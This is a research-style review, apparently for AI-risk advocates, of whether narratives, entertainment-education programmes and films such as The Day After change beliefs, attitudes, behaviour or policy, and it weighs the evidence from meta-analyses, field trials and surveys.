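Stories do worst on beliefs in this comparison. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics had a stronger influence than stories on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had a stronger influence on intentions. Oschatz and Marker, by contrast, found that stories had the stronger influence on attitudes, but they found no clear advantage on beliefs, either immediately or later. Rahmani and colleagues also found no clear advantage on beliefs. If a campaign's main goal is to raise people's estimates of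 the danger, there is little reason to expect a story to do this better than a good explainer once people are paying attention.

Reviews that compare stories with statistics have produced conflicting results for decades. According to Shen and colleagues, Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss concluded in 1997 that statistics were more persuasive. When O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed that review's data, the advantage was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 earlier reviews and found mixed evidence on whether stories are more persuasive than statistics, but a clearer advantage for stories over other comparison groups.

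*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to reconcile these results. Across 61 papers, anecdotes persuaded people more than statistics when the issue involved a severe threat, health or the reader personally, while statistics did better when the threat was mild, the subject was not health or the issue affected other people. AI risk fits both descriptions, depending on the reader. Someone who fears that an AI takeover could kill her children might respond more to a story, while someone who sees it as a technical problem for future generations might respond more to figures. Because there are no past takeovers to count, those figures would have to come from something like a survey of experts.

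### Why the reviews give different numbers

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reported effects well above those of Rahmani and colleagues. It found a correlation of 0.17 between seeing or reading a story and holding the beliefs it supports, and 0.19 for attitudes. These correlations convert to about 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations, roughly three times the figure Shen and colleagues had published a year earlier.

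Most of this gap comes from the choice of comparison group. O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that the studies in Braddock and Dillard's review compared a story with no message or an irrelevant one, so they show whether a story is better than saying nothing about the subject. Shen and colleagues compared stories with other messages on the same subject. If both messages work well, the difference between them will be small. The review by Doré and colleagues contains both kinds of study. The average effect was 0.60 against passive comparison groups and 0.19 against groups that received something else, such as plain information.

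| Review | What people in the comparison group received | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doré and colleagues, passive groups | Nothing, or a place on a waiting list | 0.60 |
| Braddock and Dillard | Nothing, or an unrelated message | 0.35 (beliefs), 0.39 (attitudes) |
| Rahmani and colleagues, main analysis | Nothing, or an unrelated message | 0.24 |
| Rahmani and colleagues, second analysis | The same information without a story | 0.23 (interval includes zero) |
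| Doré and colleagues, active groups | Plain information or another activity | 0.19 |
| Oschatz and Marker | A message without a story | 0.14 |
| Shen and colleagues | A message without a story | 0.12 |

Braddock and Dillard's figures are higher than the main result from Rahmani and colleagues, and the comparison group cannot explain the gap. The later review includes many more recent field experiments, particularly from Africa and Asia, which tend to find smaller effects. But this may be only part of the explanation, because Braddock and Dillard found no difference between research designs among their own studies. Their highest estimate, for behaviour, came from just five studies with 978 participants.

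The figures from Doré and colleagues also depend heavily on their decision to remove a study by Bekalu and colleagues because its result was so far from the others. The average over all time points was 0.28 without that study and 0.15 with it, and the interval around 0.15 included zero. The study appears to be one that Rahmani and colleagues also list, in which 627 people saw either clips from *Contagion*, a feature film about a deadly pandemic, or a plain informational message about influenza. The plain message did better. Removing an extreme result is normal in a review, but here it excluded one of the few experiments with a film about a global catastrophe. Doré and colleagues also found a lopsided pattern in the remaining results that may be a sign of selective publication.

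### From stigma and health to a future technology

Of the 63 comparisons in the main analysis by Rahmani and colleagues, 28 concerned health and 22 concerned stigma or prejudice. The experiments closest to AI risk include the *Contagion* study, three experiments with dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games*, and tests of a German post-apocalyptic film and an episode of the comedy *30 Rock* about climate change. These experiments are too few to support a separate average.

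Stories can probably reduce stigma more easily than they can change beliefs about AI risk. The estimated effect on prejudice was somewhat larger than on other subjects, although the evidence for a difference was weak. When a drama shows a likeable person with HIV, the viewer's feelings about that character are close to what the researcher will ask about. With a drama about AI, the viewer must also judge whether something like the invented event could really happen, and then perhaps form an opinion about a law.

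Doré and colleagues found their largest effects on knowledge (0.48) and on people's confidence that they could carry out the advice (0.40), and much smaller ones on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (0.16 to 0.18). The smaller figures seem a better guide to what stories about AI risk could achieve. Health campaigns can usually rely on settled facts. For example, viewers can learn from a film that a vaccine prevents cancer, and then make an appointment. They cannot learn the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way, because experts disagree about it, and they cannot do much about the danger alone.

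The same review found almost no effect (0.09) for a group of topics it calls "risk avoidance". This result may not apply to films about AI risk, because the category covers habits such as smoking. Shen and colleagues likewise found that stories had no effect on attempts to make people quit smoking or drinking. Addiction is enough to explain both results, and it doesn't affect whether people support a safety law. However, Doré and colleagues suggest that entertainment may be a poor fit for threatening subjects, because frightened people become defensive and jokes make a danger seem less serious.

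Environmental messages are a closer match to messages about AI risk, since they also concern a large danger that is partly in the future and needs a collective response. Choi and colleagues found that stories about the environment increased both people's perception of risk and their intentions to act. Many people have held opinions about smoking or immigrants for years but have thought little about advanced AI, and a story may change a weakly held opinion more easily. But an opposing message may change it back just as easily, and most of these experiments didn't include one.

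The evidence suggests that a good film about AI risk would probably have some effect on people who sit and watch it, but the size of that effect is much less certain. For planning a campaign, 0.1 is a better estimate than 0.24, and zero is a real possibility for an audience at home.

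## What have planned entertainment-education programmes achieved?

Planned entertainment-education programmes usually hold their audience for much longer than psychologists' experiments do. A serial may run for a year and send its viewers to a clinic or a class. Some of these programmes have clearly worked, even though the average effect in field experiments is only about 0.1 standard deviations. The best evidence of success comes from programmes that are not the most famous.

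### How producers build a programme

Miguel Sabido, the Mexican producer who learned from *Simplemente María*, developed his method in the 1970s. It starts with research on what the audience already believes about the problem, what stops them from acting, and which services they could use. The writers then create three kinds of character. Some behave as the campaign hopes and do well, and others do the opposite and suffer for it. The third kind, "transitional" characters, resemble the audience and change their minds slowly, with setbacks. Lena in *Handover* would be one. The story runs for months, so viewers have time to grow attached to these characters and see the results of their choices. At the end of some episodes, a well-known actor tells viewers where they can get help.

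Sabido's first serial of this kind, *Ven conmigo* ("Come with me"), followed adults in a literacy class in 1975 and 1976. About 840,000 people enrolled in Mexico's adult education scheme that year, roughly nine times as many as the year before. *Acompáñame* ("Accompany me") promoted family planning from 1977, and contraceptive sales rose faster than in previous years. These before-and-after comparisons can't rule out other causes, such as the Mexican government's expansion of family planning services at the time. The rise in literacy enrolment was so large that the serial probably caused much of it, but it could do so only because there was a scheme for viewers to join.

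### Rwanda: a year of listening

*Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") is a radio soap opera that the organisation LaBenevolencija produced after the Rwandan genocide. Two fictional communities quarrel over land and government favours, and one attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the drama in 12 communities. She matched them in pairs and chose one of each pair at random to hear it. In every community, 40 adults met once a month for a year and listened to four 20-minute episodes. The comparison communities listened to a soap opera about health in the same way.

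The drama was explicitly meant to teach people about the causes of violence and trauma, but it failed to do so. Its listeners were no more likely than the others to believe that violence builds up gradually, and they were slightly less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover. But they did give different answers about how people should behave. For someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, a year of the drama would have lowered that chance to about 40%. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree.

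Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived social norms but not personal beliefs. Her questions don't separate the two very clearly. For example, she counted "It is naive to trust" as a norm, though it could equally be a personal belief.

The most interesting result came from goodbye parties, where the researchers gave each community a portable stereo with tapes of the drama and quietly recorded how people decided to share it. In the six comparison communities, somebody usually proposed handing it to the local official and everyone agreed. Those communities voiced only one dissenting opinion in total, compared with seven in the six communities that had heard the drama. People thought the research was over, so they had little reason to perform for the researchers, but the result rests on just 12 conversations.

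Paluck and Green (2009), in *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution*, found the same pattern, with little change in many beliefs and attitudes but a substantial change in people's willingness to dissent and in how they solved communal problems. That paper draws on the same year of listening, so it is not independent confirmation. J-PAL's *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda* puts the sample at 556 people.

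### Nigeria: a test that viewers could take

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young people, sex and HIV. Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco-Olvera tested it in southern Nigeria with 4,986 people aged 18 to 25. J-PAL lists 80 screening locations, some of which showed *Shuga* while others showed a series with no educational purpose.

Eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers were twice as likely as the comparison group to get tested for HIV, and the women among them had fewer sexually transmitted infections. Laboratory tests for infections are much better evidence than survey answers, which people may change to please an interviewer. Few people in the comparison group got tested for HIV, so the doubling is a smaller change than it sounds.

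The economists also told some viewers what other young people thought about the issues in the drama. This made no clear difference, so they concluded that *Shuga* had worked mainly by informing people rather than by making them want to conform. That is nearly the reverse of the Rwandan result. Young Nigerians may have had more to learn about HIV than Rwandans had to learn about violence, which most of them had lived through.

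### Tanzania: changed attitudes, unchanged priorities

*A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage* (Green, Groves and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in 30 remote villages in the Tanga region, where a local organisation had produced a 20-episode radio drama called *Tamapendo*. In the drama, a gifted schoolgirl named Fatuma learns that her father has promised her to a rich older man. Her mother, her best friend and the boy who likes her do nothing at first but later support her, and she refuses the marriage.

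The researchers cut the serial to less than two hours and invited 1,205 villagers to a single screening, which 83% attended. Half the villages heard *Tamapendo* and half heard a drama about HIV. Two weeks later, a separate team of interviewers asked people whether a father should choose his daughter's husband without giving her a say. In the comparison villages, 82% of those who had attended said he should not, and *Tamapendo* raised that share by nine percentage points. Green and colleagues describe the change as more than half a standard deviation, based on the variation between village averages. Based on the variation between individuals, which most reviews use, it is about 0.24 standard deviations.

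The effect was mostly limited to the main plot. Listeners became less accepting of a family marrying off an underage daughter because it needs money, as Fatuma's father does. Their views did not shift in this way when they were asked about a daughter who was misbehaving or failing at school. A brief storyline about the father's violence towards his wife did not increase opposition to domestic violence.

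Fifteen months later, the nine-point difference had shrunk to between two and three points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero, partly because 90% of the comparison group now rejected forced marriage too, which left little room for a difference. There was still an effect on a more detailed question about how strongly people felt. This is some of the better evidence that a single story can have some influence a year later, and such evidence is rare. Green and colleagues counted 79 randomised trials of entertainment-education since 2014, and only five measured anything after a year or more.

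The results on politics are discouraging for anyone who wants AI to rank higher among public concerns. About 13% of the comparison group chose forced marriage as a top priority for their village, and the drama raised this by less than three points, which could be chance. Support for an imaginary candidate who promised to fight child marriage was six points lower among listeners, which could also be chance.

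The HIV drama did better. *A Radio Drama's Effects on HIV Attitudes and Policy Priorities* (Green, Groves and Manda, 2021) used the same experiment, with the *Tamapendo* villages as the comparison group, and found that the HIV drama increased demand for government action. A third Tanzanian drama shows villagers campaigning against a corrupt deal between developers and an official. *Radio Dramas Can Build Political Support for Environmental Protection* (Rahmani, Emmanuel and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 1,360 people in 34 villages and, as its title indicates, also found a political effect.

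One explanation is that people make political demands when they see a problem as the government's job. Governments supply HIV medicine and can stop developers, whereas fathers arrange marriages. If this explanation is right, a drama about AI should show somebody demanding a law, not just a machine going wrong. But it rests on three dramas about different subjects, and nobody has tested it by comparing two versions of the same story.

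The effect also depends on who hears the story. *Father of the bride or steel magnolias* (2022) reports a trial in rural Pakistan that offered the same entertainment-education programme to men and boys, to women and girls, or to both. Child marriage fell significantly in households where the programme reached the men, with or without the women, presumably because the men had more say over when their daughters married. A small number of legislators and company executives make the decisions that matter most for AI risk, and a popular film reaches them only indirectly.

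### Programmes that disappointed

After the Rwandan study, Paluck tested whether discussion would make a radio drama more effective. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, some regions received a soap opera about conflict, and others received the same soap opera followed by a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss it. The talk show increased discussion, but it also left listeners less tolerant, more preoccupied with their grievances and less willing to help people they disliked.

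The economist Kjetil Bjorvatn and colleagues tested a Tanzanian television series about entrepreneurs on secondary-school students. The series may have made some of them more interested in business, but their school results got worse. They seem to have concluded that school mattered less, which the series was not meant to teach.

Both programmes failed even though people paid attention to them. They might have looked successful if the evaluations had measured only discussion in Congo and only interest in business in Tanzania.

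### The designated driver

Advocates in rich countries most often want to copy an American campaign. In 1988 Jay Winsten of the Harvard School of Public Health began asking Hollywood writers and producers to mention the "designated driver", the person in a group who agrees not to drink and drives the others home. The idea had come from Scandinavia, and few Americans used the term. Winsten asked only for a line or a short scene, not a whole episode. Harvard did not pay for these mentions, whereas the US government later paid for anti-drug messages. Over four seasons, more than 160 prime-time episodes included the idea, in series such as *Cheers* and *L.A. Law*. The networks also broadcast public service announcements.

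The phrase soon entered the dictionary, and in a 1991 poll about half of Americans under 30 said they had been a designated driver. Deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell by about 30% between 1988 and 1994.

Nobody can say how much of that fall the campaign caused. The deaths had been falling since the early 1980s, when Mothers Against Drunk Driving began its own campaign. By 1988 every state had raised the drinking age to 21, and many were making it easier to suspend a drunk driver's licence. More people were wearing seat belts, and a recession in 1990 and 1991 reduced driving. Network television reached the whole country at once, so there was no similar place without the campaign to use as a comparison.

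The case that the campaign spread the phrase "designated driver" and the habit of choosing one is much stronger, because few other organisations were promoting them so widely. It is less certain that the habit saved many lives, because some groups choose the person who has drunk least rather than someone who hasn't drunk at all, and some passengers drink more when they have a lift home.

### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

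Economists have tried to solve the problem of national broadcasts by comparing places where a programme was more popular with places where it was less so. Their best-known attempt concerns *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series that began in June 2009 and showed how hard life was for teenage mothers. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine reported in 2015 that it had reduced teenage births in the United States by 4.3%.

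Kearney and Levine used MTV's ratings from before the series existed to predict how many teenagers in each local television market would watch it. Comparing markets by their actual audiences would be misleading, since teenagers in some places might watch the series because pregnancy was already on their minds. After the series began, births fell more in the markets with larger predicted audiences.

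This method works only if birth rates in the two kinds of market would have changed in parallel without the series. Suppose that after the series began, the birth rate fell by five in a city where people watched a lot of MTV and by two in a city where they watched little. The extra three would be counted as the effect of the series. But if the first city's rate had already been falling by three more each year than the second's, the series might have had no effect.

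David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner reproduced every result in the original paper, but argued that this assumption was false. They extended the data back to 1999 and tested the method with false start dates for the series. When they used data from 2002 to 2007 and a false start date in mid-2006, the results showed *16 and Pregnant* reducing births three years before it aired.

In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, Kearney and Levine (2016) accept that the trends were not parallel in that earlier period but argue that this doesn't matter, because their own data began in 2005 and they see a sudden drop exactly when the series started. They also tested a pretend start in early 2008, which gave an estimate of −1.3 that was not statistically significant, compared with −3.6 for the real start.

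That test is weaker than it sounds because its standard error was 1.7, which gives a margin of error from about −4.6 to 2.0. That range includes the estimate for the real series, so the test can't rule out that existing trends explain the whole effect. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2020), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, use this dispute to warn against treating a failure to detect different trends as proof that there were none. They add that even parallel trends in the past don't guarantee parallel trends later.

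The result also depends on how researchers model the trends. When Jaeger and colleagues let each market follow its own curved trend, the estimate for 2005 to 2010 shrank by a third but remained statistically significant. The estimate for 2001 to 2012 shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer significant. In their published 2020 version, the estimated effect disappeared when they allowed trends to vary with a market's ethnic mix or unemployment rate.

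The series may well have prevented some births. Kearney and Levine found many tweets from viewers who said it made them want to use birth control. But the 4.3% figure is too fragile to show that television can change behaviour across a country, and advocates should stop presenting it as settled.

### What the successes share

The successful programmes have some features in common, which most projects about AI risk have only in part.

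| Programme | Repetition | Clear action | Local problem | Group audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Musekeweya*, Rwanda | A year of monthly sessions | Speak up when you disagree | Yes | Yes |
| *MTV Shuga*, Nigeria | Several episodes | Get an HIV test | Yes | Yes |
| *Tamapendo*, Tanzania | One session | Let a girl choose her husband | Yes | Yes |
| Designated driver, US | Four television seasons | Choose a sober driver | Yes | No |
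| A typical film about AI risk | One viewing | Contact a legislator | No | Sometimes |

These features don't guarantee success. The Congolese programme had repetition, a local problem and plenty of discussion, and it made people less tolerant. Repetition isn't always necessary either, since *Tamapendo* worked after one session. In Rwanda, both sets of communities listened in groups and had similar amounts of discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether discussion helped. Group listening may have helped mostly by making sure people heard the programme.

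Repetition and discussion are the easiest features for an AI campaign to achieve. A YouTube channel can cover AI risk every week, although its regular viewers probably already care about it. *The AI Doc* comes with a discussion guide. Making the problem local is harder, because no viewer knows a victim of an AI takeover, whereas Tanzanian villagers knew real girls like Fatuma. A writer can still set a story in a hospital or power station that viewers recognise, as *Handover* does.

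An AI campaign is weakest in the action it can ask viewers to take. A young Nigerian who watched *Shuga* could take an HIV test that week and learn the result. An American who watches a film about AI can write to a senator, but will probably never find out whether the letter made a difference. A campaign could narrow this gap by waiting until a legislature is considering a particular bill and asking viewers to support it before the vote.

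## What did The Day After change?

*The Day After*, an American television film about nuclear war, is a closer precedent for films about AI risk than the dramas from Rwanda, Nigeria and Tanzania. It showed a catastrophe that had never happened and that viewers could do little on their own to prevent. When ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, about 100 million of the country's roughly 234 million people watched. Researchers who surveyed the public at the time reported that viewers became more anxious about nuclear war, but few seem to have changed their minds about nuclear policy. These effects are much smaller than those claimed for the film since. The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* calls it arguably the most effective public-service announcement in history, and some admirers credit it with a nuclear treaty.

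### The film and the campaign around it

The film is set in and around Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence, and follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman from a missile base. A crisis in Germany escalates into nuclear war, and by the end almost all the main characters are dead or dying. Viewers never learn which side fired first, and no character argues for or against nuclear weapons. The film ends with a warning that a real attack would probably be worse, and a hope that nations will find "the means to avert the fateful day".

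Brandon Stoddard, the head of ABC's film division, had the idea for *The Day After* after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. His daughter recalls in The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023) that he wanted Americans to talk about nuclear war and decide what to do about it, and that he always denied the film was political. But Nicholas Meyer, the director, hoped it would prevent Ronald Reagan's re-election, according to Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast*. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, quotes Meyer telling journalists that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar". Officials in Reagan's administration had claimed that Americans could survive a nuclear war, and one had said that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around".

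The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign and its allies, who wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, saw the film as a recruitment tool. They obtained advance copies, produced discussion guides and radio advertisements, and organised viewing parties and vigils. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear doctors' group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes. Education Week (1983) reported that ABC was distributing an eight-page viewers' guide with background information and a reading list. But the network refused to show one group's advertisement for an anti-nuclear phone line during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

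The film alone was only partly a campaign by Singhal and Rogers's definition. Stoddard wanted a national conversation but did not seek a particular outcome, and the freeze groups added a specific goal and most of the organised activity. Conservatives also publicised the film. The television preacher Jerry Falwell, for example, demanded equal airtime for supporters of nuclear deterrence. Overpeck thinks the controversy enlarged the audience, which was tens of millions bigger than forecast.

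The White House tried to use the film to its advantage. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, President Reagan called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to continue his policies. Straight after the film, ABC broadcast a live interview with the secretary of state, George Shultz, who said that American policy had prevented the kind of war it showed. When the presenter, Ted Koppel, asked whether ordinary citizens could do anything, Shultz suggested that they support the president's policies (Powell, 2023, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*). In the panel discussion afterwards, the astronomer Carl Sagan said that a real war would be even worse than the film, and Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, asked whether the country was to make policy "by scaring ourselves to death".

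Most experiments on stories include no opposing message. Many people who watched *The Day After* heard one from the secretary of state that same night, which makes the broadcast a harder but more realistic test of a story's influence.

### What the surveys found

Researchers could not randomly assign people to watch a national broadcast, so they surveyed people before and after it. Several also compared viewers with non-viewers.

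*Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (Nelson and Slem, 1984) provides the clearest evidence that the film itself affected people. The researchers gave 370 university students the same questionnaire eight days before the film and ten days after it, without revealing its purpose, and only then asked who had watched. Only the viewers became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects. Both groups were exposed to the same news, so other events are unlikely to explain the difference. But the students who chose to watch may worry more easily than those who didn't.

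The evidence is mixed on whether the film made nuclear war more salient to the public. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found a substantial effect on salience. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. They concluded that watching the film made people more likely to name a nuclear issue as a main concern. But when people compared nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad, watching the film made no difference to the importance they gave it. With so few interviews beforehand, chance could easily produce a difference of ten percentage points, so neither of Miller and Quarles's results is secure.

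National polls suggest any rise in concern was small or brief. Powell collected the answers to a question that pollsters asked several times. The share of people who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in late September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In early December, less than three weeks after the film, the share was 60%. Americans also ranked economic problems above nuclear war every year from 1982 to 1994.

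The film and its publicity seem to have left people feeling less powerful. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people afterwards had less faith in their own ability to help prevent a nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and were less keen to survive it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. These results are compatible, since people can plan to take part even if they doubt it will achieve anything.

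Few people seem to have carried out such plans. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement. According to Overpeck, the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls, but ABC received only about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. The hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

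Opinions on policy moved least. In the same national study, which Adams and colleagues (1984) first reported in *Before and After "The Day After"*, interviewers telephoned 510 people on the evening of the broadcast, before it began, and 418 after it ended. The study found no change in support for a freeze by both superpowers, in opposition to unilateral disarmament, or in views on how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The one clear shift helped Reagan. Interviewers asked whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Before the film, 47% declined to choose either man, and afterwards 58% did. Crossen and colleagues call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Some of the later respondents may also have heard Shultz defend the president before they were interviewed.

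These interviews rule out a large shift in opinion but not a small one. Suppose 80% of people supported a freeze beforehand, as in some polls from 1982. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the average for field experiments, would raise support among viewers to about 83%. A survey of this size would usually miss a rise of three points and miss a rise of five about half the time.

The strangest result comes from *When Imagination Defies Television*, in which Steyaert and colleagues (1985) questioned 63 students before and after the film, and another 316 who had not seen it. Viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, but non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. They suggest that the publicity made non-viewers think about nuclear war without the film's images to put them off it. That is possible, but they acknowledge that most other studies of the film found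 nothing similar. Students who skipped the film may also have reacted differently to that autumn's news for unrelated reasons. The result is too weak to show that publicity for a frightening film backfires on people who don't watch it.

Physicians for Social Responsibility (2018), in *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"*, credits the film with a "major role" in shaping public opinion about nuclear weapons. Schofield and Pavelchak's work supports that claim if opinion means feelings, concerns and intentions, but none of these surveys supports it for views on policy. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, also cite the film. Advocates can fairly use Schofield and Pavelchak's survey as evidence that a film and the argument around it can get people's attention, but not that a film will win support for a law.

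### The film or the publicity?

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured appeared across their whole sample, not only among viewers. They took this as a sign that the widely publicised controversy had contributed to the film's impact. The coverage went on for weeks, and somebody who missed the film could still have read *Newsweek*'s cover story about it, watched Koppel's panel or heard colleagues arguing about it.

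The film's total effect is very hard to measure because no comparison group escaped the publicity. Suppose that worry, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by six points among non-viewers because of the publicity, and by eight points among viewers. Comparing the two groups would give an effect of only two points, which leaves out the effect of the publicity the film caused. Looking only at viewers would give all eight points, but that figure would include the effects of anything else that happened at the time, such as the arrival of new American missiles in West Germany that month.

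Nelson and Slem's students are a partial exception, since only those who watched the film became more anxious. A newspaper can probably make an issue seem as important as a film can, but watching a city burn may frighten people in a way that reading about it does not.

The changes among people who had not watched suggest that a film can influence people who never see it, which is partly good news for AI campaigners. But it can do so only if journalists and politicians argue about it, and that gives its opponents airtime too.

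### Why opinions on policy barely moved

Most Americans already believed much of what the film showed. In March 1982, 53% told pollsters they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war. As many as eight in ten supported a nuclear freeze that year, although about as many suspected the Soviet Union would not honour one.

The political argument was mostly about that suspicion, and the film did not address it. Nelson and Slem found that students' attitudes to arms control correlated with their beliefs about Soviet intentions, the importance of nuclear superiority, and the probability and effects of a war. The film changed only the beliefs about effects, and Nelson and Slem give this as the reason viewers' attitudes to arms control did not change. A viewer could watch the destruction of Lawrence in horror and conclude that America needed more missiles to deter an attack. *Handover* would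 have the same weakness if it showed a terrible blackout but gave viewers no reason to think that a safety law could have prevented it.

People with firm opinions also interpreted the film to suit their views. Overpeck describes a television news programme's interviews with two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the issue. Both families took the film as an argument for disarmament, but the Bartons, who supported a nuclear freeze, welcomed it as a slap in the face for complacent people, while the Levys dismissed it as propaganda.

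The surveys may have ended too soon to catch slower changes. Adams and colleagues finished their interviews on the night of the broadcast, and Nelson and Slem waited only ten days. Six months after the broadcast, one high-school student told the *New York Times* that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their first vote that autumn, and that the film "had something to do with that". Another student called the film a flop. By November 1985, the share of Americans who would not want to survive a nuclear war had risen to 63%. The film may have contributed, but so may Sagan's widely publicised warning of a "nuclear winter", in which dust and smoke would block the sun and freeze crops. The share who thought a nuclear war was likely was generally falling in those years.

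Adams later surveyed people before and after *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series about life under Soviet occupation that conservatives might have expected to help their side. He again found almost no change, the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reported. The share who thought the United States spent too much on its military was 45% before the series and 42% among viewers afterwards.

### Did the film change Reagan's policy?

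A film that doesn't change public opinion could still matter if it changes a president's mind. Meyer says of Reagan in The Bulwark, "I changed his mind." Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the film contributed to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". The Nation calls the film a turning point for foreign policy and links it to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole category of nuclear missiles. It also reports, without giving a source, that the administration sent Meyer a telegram saying his film had played a part in the 1986 arms talks.

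The film affected Reagan. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, the day he watched it at Camp David, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. In his *Diary Entry* for 9 December, nearly three weeks after the broadcast, he complained about "pacifist loud talkers" and favoured asking Congress for a defence budget of $305 billion.

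The order of events is a bigger problem for the claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option", the removal of all intermediate-range missiles from Europe |
| April 1982 | He says that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| February 1983 | He agrees to meet the Soviet ambassador, and they talk for two hours |
| March 1983 | He calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announces a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative |
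| September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| November 1983 | A NATO exercise, Able Archer, alarms Soviet leaders; ABC broadcasts the film; new American missiles arrive in West Germany |
| January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes the Soviet leader |
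| February 1987 | Gorbachev offers to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from the missile shield |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

Reagan had proposed the central idea of the INF Treaty, the zero option, almost two years before he saw the film. He had also said, 18 months before seeing it, that nobody could win a nuclear war. One former official claims that the administration designed the zero option so that the Soviet Union would reject it. If so, the film could still have made Reagan more serious about the proposal. But the treaty was signed four years after the broadcast, when the Soviet Union had a different leader.

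Historians disagree about whether Reagan changed course in late 1983. Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that he did, because he had come to fear that confrontation could get out of control and end in nuclear war. She names three causes: the film, the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner, and NATO's Able Archer exercise. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* disputes her argument, citing quiet diplomacy that Reagan had approved in early 1983, months before any of these events.

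Reagan's writing gives some support to both views. In the diary entry where he dismissed the film as propaganda, he also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should reassure them, and that he and Shultz had discussed new ways to communicate with Moscow. He gave Soviet fear as the reason, not the film. On the same day, he heard a briefing on America's plans for responding to a nuclear attack, and he recalled in his 1990 autobiography that the events in the briefing resembled those in the film. This is the best evidence for the film's influence, since it suggests that he had its story in mind when his generals briefed him. The Bulwark says that Reagan acknowledged in the autobiography that the film had put him on the path to the treaty, but the passages that Overpeck and The Nation cite from the book do not contain this acknowledgment.

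Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* explains the treaty without mentioning the film. Wittner, who interviewed Reagan's former officials, credits mass protests in Europe and America, nervous allied governments, a Congress that wanted arms talks in return for funding new missiles, and Gorbachev. If he is right, the film could have helped indirectly by strengthening the protest movement. But the freeze movement was already past its peak by late 1983, and the surveys found no growth in support for it. The film may even have delayed the treaty. Overpeck reports that it was one reason Reagan wanted faster research on the missile shield, and disagreement over the shield held up the treaty until Gorbachev set that disagreement aside.

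The film probably deepened Reagan's horror of nuclear war, but there is little sign that it changed what he did about it. He was also unusually likely to be influenced by a film. He was a former actor, and a few months earlier he had watched *WarGames*, a thriller about a computer hacker who almost starts a nuclear war, and asked his top national security officials whether such a thing could really happen. The next president may not take films about AI as seriously.

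## Did films about climate change and other dangers change opinion or policy?

Films about climate change have probably made many viewers more concerned, but the few studies that followed people for months found that most of the effect faded. One of these films opened in some places and not in others, so researchers could study its effects more rigorously than those of *The Day After*. The best evidence that a film contributed to new laws comes from *Gasland*, a documentary about gas drilling, though local activists also did much to bring those laws about.

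### More concerned, but less certain

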